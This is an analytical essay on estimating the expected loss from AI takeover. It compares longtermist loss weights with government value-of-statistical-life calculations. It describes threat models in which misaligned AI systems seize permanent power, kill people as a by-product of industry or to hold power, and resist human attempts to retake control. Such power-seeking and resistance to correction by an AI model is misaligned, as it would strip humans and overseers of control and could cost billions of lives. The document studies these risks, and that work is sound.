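# How bad is losing control to AI if most people survive? Longtermist and present-generation estimates of expected loss

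## What survivable loss of control means and how expected loss is calculated

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence mostly consider two outcomes. In one, every human dies. In the other, most people survive, but they live under AI systems they can no longer overrule, and neither they nor their descendants ever regain that power. Writers often call both outcomes an "existential catastrophe", the standard term for an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not people survive it. The category is useful for some purposes but poorly suited to estimating how many people would die.

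*Extinction* means that every human dies. *Survivable loss of control* means that most humans live but humanity permanently loses the power to steer its future. Either could result from a *takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions, gain effectively all power. If AI systems seized power and people overthrew them ten years later, that would be a disaster, but it would not count as loss of control in this sense because people would again be deciding what happens next. Handing decisions to machines also does not count if people can take those decisions back.

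### What survival could look like

In the most discussed version of survivable loss of control, AI systems take nearly everything and leave humans a small share. The AIs would give up very little by doing this. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt imagines AIs that build industry very quickly and then spread into space. He thinks keeping people physically alive through the build-out would probably slow it by less than a month. Since the AIs would eventually reach vast resources, that delay would lose them well under a billionth of the total.

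Survival on those terms could be comfortable or wretched. The AIs might leave the Earth roughly as it is. They might use fewer resources by wrecking the oceans and the biosphere and keeping people in a shelter. Or they might scan people's brains and run the scans as software ("uploads"), which would use the least, something like a trillionth of resources.

AI systems could also rule people directly, deciding where they live and what they may do. In a mild version, daily life might stay much the same or even improve, but nobody could vote the rulers out. In the most extreme version, most people are dead and the few who remain live like animals in a zoo. That case is hard to call "survivable", and some forecasters count it as extinction.

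Humans could also lose control without violence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that small, steady improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state until people no longer control any of them, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Study warns*. This might happen without a takeover. Greenblatt's definition of takeover explicitly excludes power that AIs gain by paying or trading with humans and mostly keeping their side of the deal, so his estimates of how many people die do not apply if humans gradually lose control through commerce.

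### One question, two endings

Surveys tend to combine extinction and survivable loss of control in a single question. The best-known example comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 survey included a question on how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

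AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for a year earlier. AI Impacts also asked two variants, one about a failure to control advanced AI and one with a limit of 100 years. In the latest edition, the three versions received 1,489 answers in total, with 51% of researchers answering 10% or higher and 26% answering 25% or higher.

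Calculations that use these numbers call for some caution. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten people replied. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which the team drew its sample. Publishing papers on machine learning also doesn't prove that someone is good at forecasting its effects on the world.

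Even if the researchers were excellent forecasters, their answers to this question wouldn't show how many deaths they expect. Suppose two of them both answer 10%. One thinks that AI will either kill everybody or do nothing terrible. The other thinks that AI systems might take charge and leave nearly everyone alive. With about eight billion people on Earth, the first researcher's answer implies 800 million expected deaths, and the second's implies hardly any.

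The word "similarly" makes this worse, because each respondent has to decide privately whether a given loss of control is as severe as extinction. Someone who thinks life under AI rule would be nearly as bad as death will include it, while someone who thinks it would be humiliating but tolerable may leave it out. The answers therefore already contain each respondent's own value judgement, which can't be separated out afterwards.

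### Expected loss and the loss weight

The remedy is to keep two things separate: how likely an outcome is, and how much is lost if it happens. The *loss weight*, written *w*, is the share of value lost in an outcome. It is 0 if nothing is lost and 1 if everything is. It can go above 1, since some outcomes might be worse than there being nothing at all. *Expected loss* is the sum, over all outcomes, of probability times loss weight:

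expected loss = (probability₁ × *w*₁) + (probability₂ × *w*₂) + …

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that humans have an 80% chance of keeping control, a 10% chance of losing it but surviving, and a 10% chance of dying out. Two people agree on these probabilities and disagree only about how bad it would be to lose control but survive.

| Outcome | Probability | *w*, if losing control is nearly everything | *w*, if staying alive is nearly everything |
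|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Survivable loss of control | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Extinction | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected loss** | | **0.19** | **0.11** |

The same forecast gives different expected losses depending on the weight assigned to survivable loss of control. With a weight of 0.9, survivable loss of control makes up almost half of the expected loss (0.09 of 0.19). With a weight of 0.1, it makes up about an eleventh (0.01 of 0.11), which is small enough to ignore in a rough estimate. If AI rule were bad enough to deserve a weight of 1.5, the total would rise to 0.25, and the survivable outcome would contribute more than extinction.

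Comparing such totals can be misleading, because a loss weight is a share, and people who disagree about ethics are usually taking shares of different things. Someone who counts every future generation measures the loss as a share of the whole human future, while someone who counts only the living measures it as a share of what remains of eight billion lives. Losing 0.11 of the second is not a bit more than half as bad as losing 0.19 of the first, because the wholes differ in size, possibly by an enormous factor.

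The two kinds of accounting differ in the total against which they measure loss. *Longtermist accounting* includes all future generations, who could be so numerous that they dominate the total. Longtermists therefore give little credit for bare survival, since people who permanently lose control lose most of that future.

*Present-generation accounting* measures loss only by what happens to people alive today. Some people use it because they hold a *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist regardless of the choice. Others follow the usual practice of government agencies in weighing risks to life.

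### A forecast of deaths

To compare the two families one needs a forecast that separates extinction from survival, which the survey question cannot provide. Greenblatt's notes do provide one. Given takeover, he guesses, extinction is about 25% likely. In the other 75% of cases about 35% of people die. Write *e* for the probability of extinction given takeover, *d* for the fraction of people who die in takeovers that stop short of extinction, and *D*, the *death share*, for the expected fraction of people alive today who die, given takeover. Then:

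*D* = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *d* = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He rounds this to half. It is an average over very different worlds, some with no survivors and some with hardly any deaths, so it does not imply that a typical takeover would kill half of humanity. The forecast is also conditional on a takeover and gives no value for *p*, the probability that one happens.

Greenblatt defines death unusually broadly. He counts people as dead if AIs alter them so drastically, without their informed consent, that they effectively become someone else. If an AI rewired everybody's brain to adore it, he would count everybody as dead. He also counts uploading someone against their will as death, unless they would be fine with it on reflection, but he counts a consensual upload as survival. His definition of death therefore covers some of the most sinister outcomes that might otherwise be called survival.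 It doesn't cover all of them, and he notes that people might also suffer things short of death that are as bad or worse.

His definition of extinction includes any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, but he adds the full 25% probability to the deaths of people alive today. An extinction in year 200 would kill nobody now living (barring very long lives), so if any of that probability belongs to late extinctions, his figure for present-day deaths is a little high.

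If AIs had all the power and no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry, as the oceans boiled or the AIs took the biosphere apart for energy and material. The estimate falls below 100% because keeping humans alive would take only a billionth of the AIs' resources, so even a very faint motive could be enough. Greenblatt thinks it perhaps 85% likely that the AIs would have such a motive, either because they care slightly about humans or because somebody else, such as aliens they meet later, would compensate them for keeping humans alive. He gives a chance of around 20% that a faint motive fails anyway, because the AIs are in a hurry, are racing each other, or never act on such a low priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of roughly 70% that the motive exists and is enough.

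After some adjustments, mostly for AIs with much stronger motives to spare people, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. AIs might also kill people to gain or keep power. If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, he guesses that this kills about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction. Finally, AIs might actively want people dead, perhaps because of a quirk of training, which he thinks adds a 4% chance of extinction. Together, the three causes give about a 23% chance of extinction, close to the 25% he states.

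Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic "very speculative". He also says he ran out of time to discuss in detail why AIs would have a faint motive to spare people, yet most of the forecast's optimism depends on his 85% estimate that they would. One commenter who shared many of his intuitions put the chance of AIs caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. Under Greenblatt's default assumption, that figure would imply extinction in roughly 85% of takeovers or more, unless the AIs turn out not to want rapid expansion.

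Another reader, commenting on the copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI that cares slightly about the Earth may not give up even a little to preserve it. Suppose that preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy the AI could have colonised later. Even if that galaxy is only a billionth of what the AI can reach, the reader argued, an AI that likes the Earth a little and galaxies a lot will always take the galaxy. Greenblatt answered that by caring he meant actually making small sacrifices when the decision comes up, as people do. He suggested that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The critic thought this described humans fairly but was a bad guess about systems produced by reinforcement learning. The human example does seem to prove little about such systems, but that leaves the probability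 that they would care in this way unknown and doesn't show that it is low.

The researcher John Clark Levin disagreed with Greenblatt's forecast after reading it, and puts expected deaths given takeover at around 89%. He thinks middle outcomes are rare because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He also points out that most airliner accidents kill nobody, and that about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone aboard, while few kill a third or a half of the passengers. The analogy is loose, as he admits, but his point about resistance is a good one, and Greenblatt's deaths from industry do seem to require a population that doesn't resist.

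However, some of the gap between 50% and 89% may come from a difference in which outcomes count as takeovers. Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills under 1%. Dropping the 63% and assuming that half of all people die in the middle band reproduces his 89%, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89. If he calculated it this way, his figure excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody, which are the clearest example of survivable loss of control. Greenblatt's average allows for them.

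Both men say that, on most worldviews, their disagreement should not change what people do. A longtermist can easily accept this, but it is harder for someone who counts only the living, because raising *D* from 50% to 89% adds about three billion expected deaths to every takeover.

The two estimates are the considered judgments of two well-informed people, not measurements, because no one has observed a takeover. Greenblatt's forecast is more useful for comparing accounts because it gives separate figures for extinction and other deaths.

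| Symbol | Meaning | Greenblatt | Levin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability of takeover | not given | not given directly |
| *e* | Probability of extinction, given takeover | about 25% | combined with near-extinction |
| *d* | Fraction who die in takeovers short of extinction | about 35% | not given |
| *D* | Expected fraction of people alive today who die, given takeover | about 50% | about 89% |
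| *h* | Survivor harm: share of the value of a survivor's remaining life lost by living under AI rule | not given | not given |
| *N* | Future weight: value of all later generations under human control, as a multiple of the value of the remaining lives of people alive today | not given | not given |

A forecast of deaths, however accurate, would not fill in the last two rows. Survivor harm depends on how AI systems would treat survivors and how much the survivors would mind. The future weight depends partly on how many people could ever live and partly on whether people who do not exist yet should count at all.

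## The longtermist case for counting survival without control almost as extinction

Longtermists think the future weight, *N*, is so large that the remaining lives of everyone now alive barely register in the total. If they are right, only a few more steps lead to the conclusion that losing control is nearly as bad as extinction, even if everybody survives:

1. The future could hold vastly more value than the present.
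2. Most of that value depends on who directs the resources beyond Earth.
3. A takeover would permanently end human direction of those resources.
4. People who survive with a tiny remnant of the resources therefore save only a tiny part of the value.

The number of deaths isn't a factor in this argument, so the estimated loss is almost the same whether eight billion people survive or eight thousand. A longtermist can accept this conclusion, which can sound callous, and still think that each living person matters exactly as much as anyone else, because the living are a very small minority of everyone who could ever exist.

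### How large the future could be

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to quantify the first step. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ (ten billion) people living ordinary biological lives, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, more than ten trillion times the number alive today.

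His larger estimate does without bodies. He supposes that a civilisation could use the resources around each star to run 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Then 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds running at once, or roughly 10³⁸ lives per century. This figure needs more assumptions than the first, including that a simulated life is worth as much as a biological one. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter for his purposes, only that they are huge. (How far anyone should rely on such numbers is a separate dispute.)

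Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters far more than developing technology quickly, although delay also loses potential lives. Even on the biological estimate, more than ten trillion are lost for every second that people put off settling the supercluster. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. He calculates that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, roughly because 1% of a billion years is ten million years.

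By the same comparison, if people overthrew an AI regime after ten years and nobody died, the longtermist loss weight would be about ten years out of a billion, or 0.00000001. If the same regime were permanent, the weight would be nearly 1, which is odd because the first ten years would be identical for the people living through them.

### What the survivors would lack

An AI takeover differs from most other ways in which humans could die out. If an asteroid killed everyone, the nearby galaxies might stay empty. After a takeover there would still be AI systems, and they would probably spread into space whether or not they had left any humans alive. The same AIs would end up in charge of the same galaxies either way. For a longtermist, then, the two outcomes differ mainly by whatever the survivors manage to keep. (If the AIs did something worthwhile with the rest, both outcomes would be less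 bad, by about the same amount.)

Greenblatt, whose forecast of deaths allows for many survivors, holds a view of this kind. In notes for Redwood Research, he wrote that even a takeover without extinction would likely make the future "much less good", because the resources of space would be put to much worse uses. He said in one forum discussion that losing control over the longer-run future counts as an existential catastrophe even if all humans survive, and in another that extinction is "not very importantly worse" than a full takeover without it.

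His opponent in the second discussion thought this view puts a concept of "the human species" far above actual human lives. Greenblatt replied that he cares about how the far future's resources are used, and that the species as such has little to do with it. In his ideal future, hardly any resources would go to literal humans. He thought a trillionth of them would easily be enough to let everyone live as long as they wanted and keep human civilisation going, though he had some sympathy for setting aside a millionth or even a thousandth.

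People alive today might get about as small a share of resources in Greenblatt's ideal future as in a takeover that spared them. He wants to save the rest for better uses, such as supporting beings whose experiences are far better than ours.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) also leaves open whether humans should keep power forever. He says sharing power with AI agents may turn out to be the right path, but people should choose it deliberately and understand what they are choosing. He worries that AI systems could force it on them before they are mature enough to decide well.

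Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect the loss to be permanent. AI systems whose goals conflict with ours would actively resist people's attempts to take power back, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but involves no adversary. The AIs might also be much better at keeping power than people are at retaking it. Even if humans first reached a compromise and kept some of their power, AIs with long-term goals would still have reasons to take the rest.

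The longtermist conclusion depends heavily on this permanence. Suppose survivors had a one-in-a-thousand chance of regaining control after a million years, with most of the galaxies still unused. If they succeeded, they would recover nearly everything, because a million years is only a thousandth of a billion years. A longtermist should value that chance at almost a thousandth of the whole future, about a million times more than a guaranteed billionth of the resources.

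Survivable loss of control excludes such recoveries by definition. But people living through an actual takeover couldn't be sure it was permanent, and a longtermist among them would have a strong reason to want survivors, because extinction would remove even a slim chance of recovery.

### Survivors and the definition of catastrophe

Longtermists have long defined existential catastrophe to include outcomes with survivors. In 2003, Bostrom applied the term "existential risk" to anything that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts existential risks into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Only the first requires everyone to die. In a flawed realisation, civilisation reaches technological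 maturity but in a form so bad and irreparable that it achieves only a small part of its potential value. An AI takeover with survivors would usually be a flawed realisation.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines existential catastrophe in the usual way, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He uses a simpler scheme that divides these catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

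Some of the milder futures under AI rule, in which people might live comfortably on a well-kept Earth, could still count as dystopias on Ord's definition, provided that nearly everything people might otherwise have achieved is gone for good. "Terrible" seems the wrong word for such futures, but Ord also allows for dystopias that most or all of their inhabitants want, and people can be content even if humanity has lost its potential.

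Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that he does not mean "humanity" to exclude the value of the environment, other animals or successors to *Homo sapiens*. Greenblatt does not claim that only humans count either.

"Potential" is harder to define. If it means the best future that remains open, a takeover might not destroy any. Carlsmith points out that the AI systems in charge could still create a wonderful future "if they wanted", just as he could jump out of a window. One could instead measure the expected value of the future, which takes into account how unlikely the AIs are to choose well. But then learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses this choice as one of those that a definition requires. Carlsmith leaves it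 unresolved and loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the ways in which civilisation could realistically develop.

Using that definition, Carlsmith gives the step from disempowerment to catastrophe its own probability. His argument has six premises. The first five run from the possibility of building powerful, goal-directed AI systems to such systems permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity by 2070. The sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which he gives a 95% probability if the other five are true.

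His probabilities for the first five multiply to about 5.4%, and including the sixth lowers that only to 5.1%, so he treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as almost the same event. He reported the overall estimate as roughly 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

None of the six premises concerns how many people die. Carlsmith says AIs might disempower people by causing extinction, but could also do so mainly through peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. His remaining 5% of doubt comes from the possibility that AI systems would create a good future by themselves. He also says he hasn't thought about this premise very much, so the figure is weaker evidence than its frequent use might suggest.

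Carlsmith's 95% is an estimate of how likely the outcome is to fall in a category that includes any drastic loss, so it isn't a loss weight of 0.95. If nothing is lost in the other 5% of cases and "drastic" means losing at least 90% of the value, the expected loss weight could be as low as 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. With the same assumption about the other 5%, it could be below 0.5 if "drastic" means losing at least half.

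*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still presents Carlsmith's argument as a leading formulation and keeps the claim about catastrophe as a separate premise. The paper objects to an earlier step. It argues that one must show not only that power would help AI systems achieve many of their goals, but also that they would care so little about the consequences that they would completely disempower humanity to achieve them. If the objection succeeds, takeover is less likely and *p* should be lower, but the objection gives no reason to think that a takeover would be less bad if it happened.

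### What a billionth of the resources is worth

A definition can say that survivable loss of control is an existential catastrophe without saying exactly how much is lost. For that, one needs to know how value depends on resources. The calculation compares what the survivors keep with what humans would have had if they had stayed in control:

*w* = 1 − (value of what survivors keep ÷ value of the future under human control)

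Suppose that survivors keep one billionth of the reachable resources and that the AIs' share is worth nothing. If value rises in strict proportion to resources, the survivors also keep one billionth of the value:

*w* = 1 − 0.000000001 = 0.999999999

On the same assumptions, extinction after a takeover has a weight of 1, so the survival of everyone on Earth changes the loss by one part in a billion. Disagreements over the chance of extinction can therefore look unimportant to a longtermist. Given a takeover, raising that chance from 10% to 90% would increase the expected loss by less than one billionth.

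Survivors might keep even less than a billionth of the resources. A billionth of Bostrom's 10¹³ stars is ten thousand stars, with room for 10¹⁴ people, more than ten thousand times the present population. If survivors kept only the Earth, with ten billion people on it, they would have one ten-trillionth of his 10²³, and the loss weight would have thirteen nines after the decimal point. Greenblatt's billionth is a limit on the share of resources the AIs would give up by sparing humans, not an estimate of the share they would let humans have.

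Pessimism about how well humans would use their resources changes the loss weight very little. Suppose that people who stayed in control would waste 99% of what they had, while the survivors of a takeover would waste none of the little they had left. The survivors' share of the value would then be a hundred times larger, but the loss weight would still be 0.9999999.

### If extra resources add less and less

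Strict proportionality is a strong assumption. It is clearly false for individuals today, since a thousand times more money doesn't make someone a thousand times better off. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money, though he adds that future technology might offer new ways to turn resources into wellbeing, such as much longer lives and greater mental powers.

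A large civilisation can avoid this limit by creating more people, each with a modest share. So the value of a whole civilisation levels off only if additional happy lives add less and less. Someone who values diversity might believe this, for example, if they think the quadrillionth life would closely resemble many earlier ones.

To see how much this matters, measure resources in multiples of what the survivors keep and call the amount *x*. The survivors have *x* = 1 and the whole reachable universe is *x* = 1,000,000,000. Now assume that value equals log₁₀(1 + *x*). This function is zero when there are no resources, and once *x* is large, each tenfold increase adds the same amount of value. Assume also that the survivors run their remnant as well as free people would, and that the AIs' share is still worth nothing. Then:

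*w* = 1 − log₁₀(2) ÷ log₁₀(1,000,000,001) ≈ 1 − 0.30 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.967

The loss is still almost total, even though growing from a tenth of the universe to all of it now adds only a ninth of the total value. But the result depends a good deal on where the curve begins to bend. If value starts to flatten at a thousandth of the remnant, so that it equals log₁₀(1 + 1,000*x*), the survivors keep a quarter of the total.

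A logarithm also never stops rising, but some people may think that value has a ceiling and that a single flourishing planet could come close to it. The formula *x* ÷ (*x* + *k*) gives value as a fraction of that ceiling, where *x* is the amount of resources and *k* is the amount needed to reach half the maximum.

| How value depends on resources | Share of value in the remnant | *w* |
|---|---|---|
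| Proportional | 0.000000001 | 0.999999999 |
| Square root | 0.00003 | 0.99997 |
| Logarithm, flattening from the size of the remnant | 0.033 | 0.967 |
| Logarithm, flattening from a thousandth of the remnant | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ceiling, with half the maximum at the size of the remnant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling, with half the maximum at a tenth of the remnant | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The survivors have one billionth of the resources in every row, but the loss weight ranges from almost 1 to 0.09. Moderately diminishing returns, such as value growing with the square root of resources, barely change the longtermist conclusion. Avoiding it requires believing that a civilization as small as the surviving one would already be close to the maximum possible value.

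The treatment of survivors also becomes important in the lower rows. If AI rule halved the value of life on the remnant, the loss weight in the last row would rise from 0.09 to about 0.55. In the first row, it would change the weight only in the tenth decimal place.

Flattening the curve also weakens the first step of the argument. With the first logarithm, the whole universe is worth about thirty times as much as the remnant, instead of a billion times. With the ceiling in the last row, it is worth only 10% more. Someone who accepts the last curve should doubt that the future could be vastly more valuable than a flourishing Earth.

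Longtermists can reply, as Bostrom anticipated, that their case doesn't require value to be perfectly aggregative, which would mean that each happy life counts in full however many others exist. He argues that it is enough if "some significant component of the good" is sufficiently aggregative. For example, the remnant might be worth 1 unit, with 0.999 coming from things that more resources can't improve and 0.001 from things that grow in proportion to resources. Expanding to the whole universe would multiply the second part by a billion, to a million units, and leave the first at 0.999. The loss weight would then be about 0.999999, even though 99.9% of the remnant's value came from things that expansion couldn't improve.

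The reply works because it compares the two components at the level of resources the survivors would keep. One could instead give each component half of the value of the entire future. Survivors would then keep the half that doesn't grow with resources but lose almost all of the other half, so the loss weight would be about 0.5. Bostrom's phrase "significant component" fits either method, and the choice between them can matter more than whether survivors get a billionth or a thousandth of the resources.

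## The government cost-benefit case for counting deaths

When a government decides whether to pay for safer roads, its analysts estimate how many deaths the work would prevent, put a money value on preventing them and compare the total with the cost. They don't need to estimate how many people could eventually live in the Virgo Supercluster. If they treated AI takeover the same way, they would count the people it killed and ignore who controlled the galaxies afterwards. A takeover that killed nobody would have a loss weight of 0, apart from any harm to the survivors.

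### How agencies price a small risk of death

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

benefit = cut in each person's risk of death × population × VSL × discount factor

VSL is the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death among them, so the VSL is $10 million. It is a price for small risks, so it doesn't mean that any of them would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

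Researchers learn what people would pay to reduce their risk of death either by asking them or by observing what they do. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give examples of the behavior researchers can observe, such as buying bike helmets and smoke alarms or taking dangerous jobs for extra pay. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to ask people directly.

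The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026, gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and the increase comes from inflation and higher real incomes.

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the deaths that clean air rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency considered its earlier valuations too uncertain. It will wait until it is "confident enough in the modeling", according to a passage quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*. Carrier Management (2026) reported that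 Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the government's method more than forty years ago, called a value of zero for lives saved "unprecedented". An agency that finds air pollution too uncertain to price would presumably think the same of AI takeover, which nobody has observed.

Analysts also give less weight to benefits that arrive later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, preventing a death ten years from now counts for about half as much as preventing one today (1 ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ 0.51), and preventing one a century from now counts for about 1/870 as much. A government that used this rate would give distant generations very little weight even if it counted them.

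The US government lowered its official discount rates in 2023 and restored the old ones in 2025. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to analyse regulations, prescribed rates of 3% and 7%. The 3% rate represents how society trades consumption now against consumption later, and the 7% rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. In November 2023 OMB switched to a default of 2%, with still lower rates for the distant future, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

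OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal programmes. The discount rates OMB (2026) published this March do not apply to regulations or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment, so the rates for regulatory analysis remain 3% and 7%.

### From road deaths to catastrophes

The American judge Richard Posner was among the first to recommend applying this method to human extinction, in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), he argued that cost-benefit analysis could help even when the probabilities are little better than informed speculation. Posner, and later Jason Matheny in 2007, made rough estimates for asteroid impacts and high-energy physics experiments.

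Shulman and Thornley apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They ask whether the US government should pay for a package of measures that would make such a catastrophe less likely. The package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

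The benefit takes five steps to calculate:

1. The package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of a world population of under 9 billion. If everyone faces the same risk, each American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 points (0.1 × 5/9).
3. There are 330 million Americans, so the package saves 181,500 of them in expectation.
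4. At a VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

Per person, each American would pay about $1,210 for a reduction in risk worth about $1,960.

Most of these inputs make the package less likely to pass a cost-benefit test. The $7 million VSL was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, when its main figure was $11.8 million. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the full cost upfront and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. They count only American lives, although the same reduction in risk would save about 5 million people worldwide in expectation. They also leave out any benefit from preventing smaller disasters, such as another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19.

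With more recent VSLs, the package passes easily:

| VSL | Value before discounting | At 3% | At 7% | Cut in risk needed to cover $400 billion, at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million (their low case) | $1.27 trillion | $945 billion | $646 billion | 0.062 points |
| $11.8 million (main figure for 2021) | $2.14 trillion | $1.59 trillion | $1.09 trillion | 0.037 points |
| $14.2 million (main figure for 2025) | $2.58 trillion | $1.92 trillion | $1.31 trillion | 0.031 points |

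The cost would have risen with prices as well, but probably not by enough to matter.

Some of the lives in the total are those of people not yet born, because a catastrophe in ten years would also kill children born before then. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved would go to Americans alive today. Their share of the $646 billion is about $517 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if only benefits to them are counted.

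The margin is thinner if the government prices healthy years of life instead of deaths. At $100,000 a year, the same cut in risk is worth about $412 billion, hardly more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often use for medical treatments, it is worth half that, and the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular moral significance and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the 1990s. They believe many of the individual measures would still pass.

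The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. To make it plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. It may be a low bar, but they say a full defence would need more space than they have.

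### Why they leave out future generations

Shulman and Thornley object to what a democratic government would have to do if it accepted the longtermist premise that future generations never existing would be an overwhelming moral loss. The government would have to impose enormous costs on the living for tiny reductions in existential risk, even though many citizens reject that premise. Shulman and Thornley make this objection without arguing that future people are worthless.

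A government might, for example, pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, even those that posed only a very small danger. It might build colonies deep underground and permanently cut the residents off from everyone else, so that they could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. To pay for all this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on things that hardly affect existential risk, such as Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and sport, so voters would soon remove it from office.

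This seems right about voters, but it doesn't settle how much is lost when humans lose control. People can refuse to pay for something and be wrong about its value. A longtermist could accept everything Shulman and Thornley say about democratic policy and still give a bloodless takeover a loss weight close to 1. (Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, which would spend far more.)

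Cost-benefit analysis can include future generations, because someone must decide whose benefits to include before adding up costs and benefits. In its main calculation, *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* counts every future generation equally and uses a discount rate of zero.

### AI catastrophes that kill fewer than 5 billion people

Before calculating what their package is worth, Shulman and Thornley estimate how dangerous the coming decades are. They take their probabilities from Ord, who gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century and engineered pandemics 3%. He gives full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance of happening at all. Treating the three as independent, they get:

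1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the risk is constant over time, this comes to about 1.85% per decade. Multiplying by 5/9 gives each American a 1.03% chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next ten years. Adjusting for people who will die of something else first lowers this to about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Ord's 10% risk estimate for AI includes existential catastrophes that people survive. Shulman and Thornley treat the full 10% as the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They state this assumption for nuclear war, but not for AI.

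If only half of the AI catastrophes killed that many people, AI would contribute 5% instead of 10%:

| Share of AI existential catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion | Combined risk per century | Combined risk per decade | An American's risk of death per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 1.85% | 1.03% |
| Half | 12.5% | 1.32% | 0.73% |
| None | 7.9% | 0.81% | 0.45% |

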